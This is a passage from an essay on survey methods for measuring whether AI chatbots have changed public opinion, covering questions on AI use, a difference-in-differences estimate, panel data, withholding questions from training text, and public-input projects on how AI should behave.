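### Recording who uses AI

To find out whether chatbots have changed opinion, researchers need to know who uses them. The standard questionnaire may not cover this, since the Greek wave 8 results have only one heading on AI, about whether people think it is good or bad for humanity. But national teams can add up to 40 questions of their own, and a few on AI use would take little time.

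Gallup has already done much of the preparation. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes questions on AI awareness and use that Gallup is asking in more than 140 countries in 2026. Gallup's researchers first interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about drafts of the questions. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them, so the final version names common uses and tools. The researchers also found that "daily" was too broad, because people who used AI once a day had quite different habits and feelings about it from those who used it many times a day.

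Simply comparing heavy and light users would be misleading. If heavy users are younger and better educated, they probably had different opinions before chatbots existed. It is better to compare how far each group has moved:

estimated effect = (H₂ − H₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

Here H₁ and H₂ are the percentages of heavy users who held a view before and after chatbots spread, and L₁ and L₂ are the corresponding percentages of light users. If the share rose from 50% to 58% among heavy users and from 44% to 47% among light users, the estimate is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points.

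This requires earlier answers from the same people, since people surveyed in 2018 could not say whether they would later use ChatGPT heavily. The Dutch part of the World Values Survey has such answers. *World Value Survey*, a project page for the Dutch data collection led by Mark Boukes, describes a panel component that follows the same people through 2012, 2020 and 2026. If the 2026 round includes questions about chatbot use, researchers can also check whether the future heavy users' answers were already diverging from everyone else's between 2012 and 2020. If the gap had grown by 3 points in those years, most of a 5-point effect would be doubtful.

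Even a good panel cannot detect an influence that reaches everyone equally. Light users read articles that others wrote with AI and talk to people who consult chatbots. If this shifts their answers by 3 points, the formula subtracts those 3 points from the estimate of AI's effect, even though AI caused them.

### Holding questions back

Unpublished questions and answers cannot be in a model's training text, so they are as useful as a survey taken after the training cutoff. A national team could withhold some of its 40 extra questions for this purpose. If it withheld all 40 and released ten a year, it would have unseen questions for about four years, although the last ten would be four years old by then.

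If questions are held back, outsiders cannot check the results until the release. The European Values Study allows no embargo and requires its partners to let their data go public as soon as the quality is good enough. The World Values Survey may set its own embargo, and its national teams see new data before the public does. Holding questions back would therefore be easier outside Europe.

Secrecy also does nothing about opinions that respondents took from a chatbot.

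### Asking the public about AI more often

Some newer projects ask people directly how AI should behave, which the large value surveys hardly do. Global Dialogues, run by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, repeatedly surveys people in dozens of countries about AI. Community Alignment, a dataset released in 2025, records which of several model responses people in five countries prefer. OpenAI's collective alignment project, also from 2025, had roughly a thousand people around the world judge model responses and compared their views with the company's written rules for its models.

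These projects can cover what the World Values Survey leaves out, such as when an assistant should give unwelcome advice, and they can do so within months instead of years. They are fast largely because they recruit online, which brings back the problems of self-selected samples and AI-written answers. They also have no AI-free version to compare against. People who choose between model-written responses can only pick from what models already produce, and the chatbots they use may have influenced their preferences.

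Including a dozen questions from wave 7 in every such exercise would partly solve this problem. If 60% of the Kenyan participants give an answer that 35% of Kenyans gave in wave 7, either the participants are unusual or opinion has changed, and wave 8 can help show which. Without such questions, nobody can tell how well the participants' views on chatbots represent those of other Kenyans.
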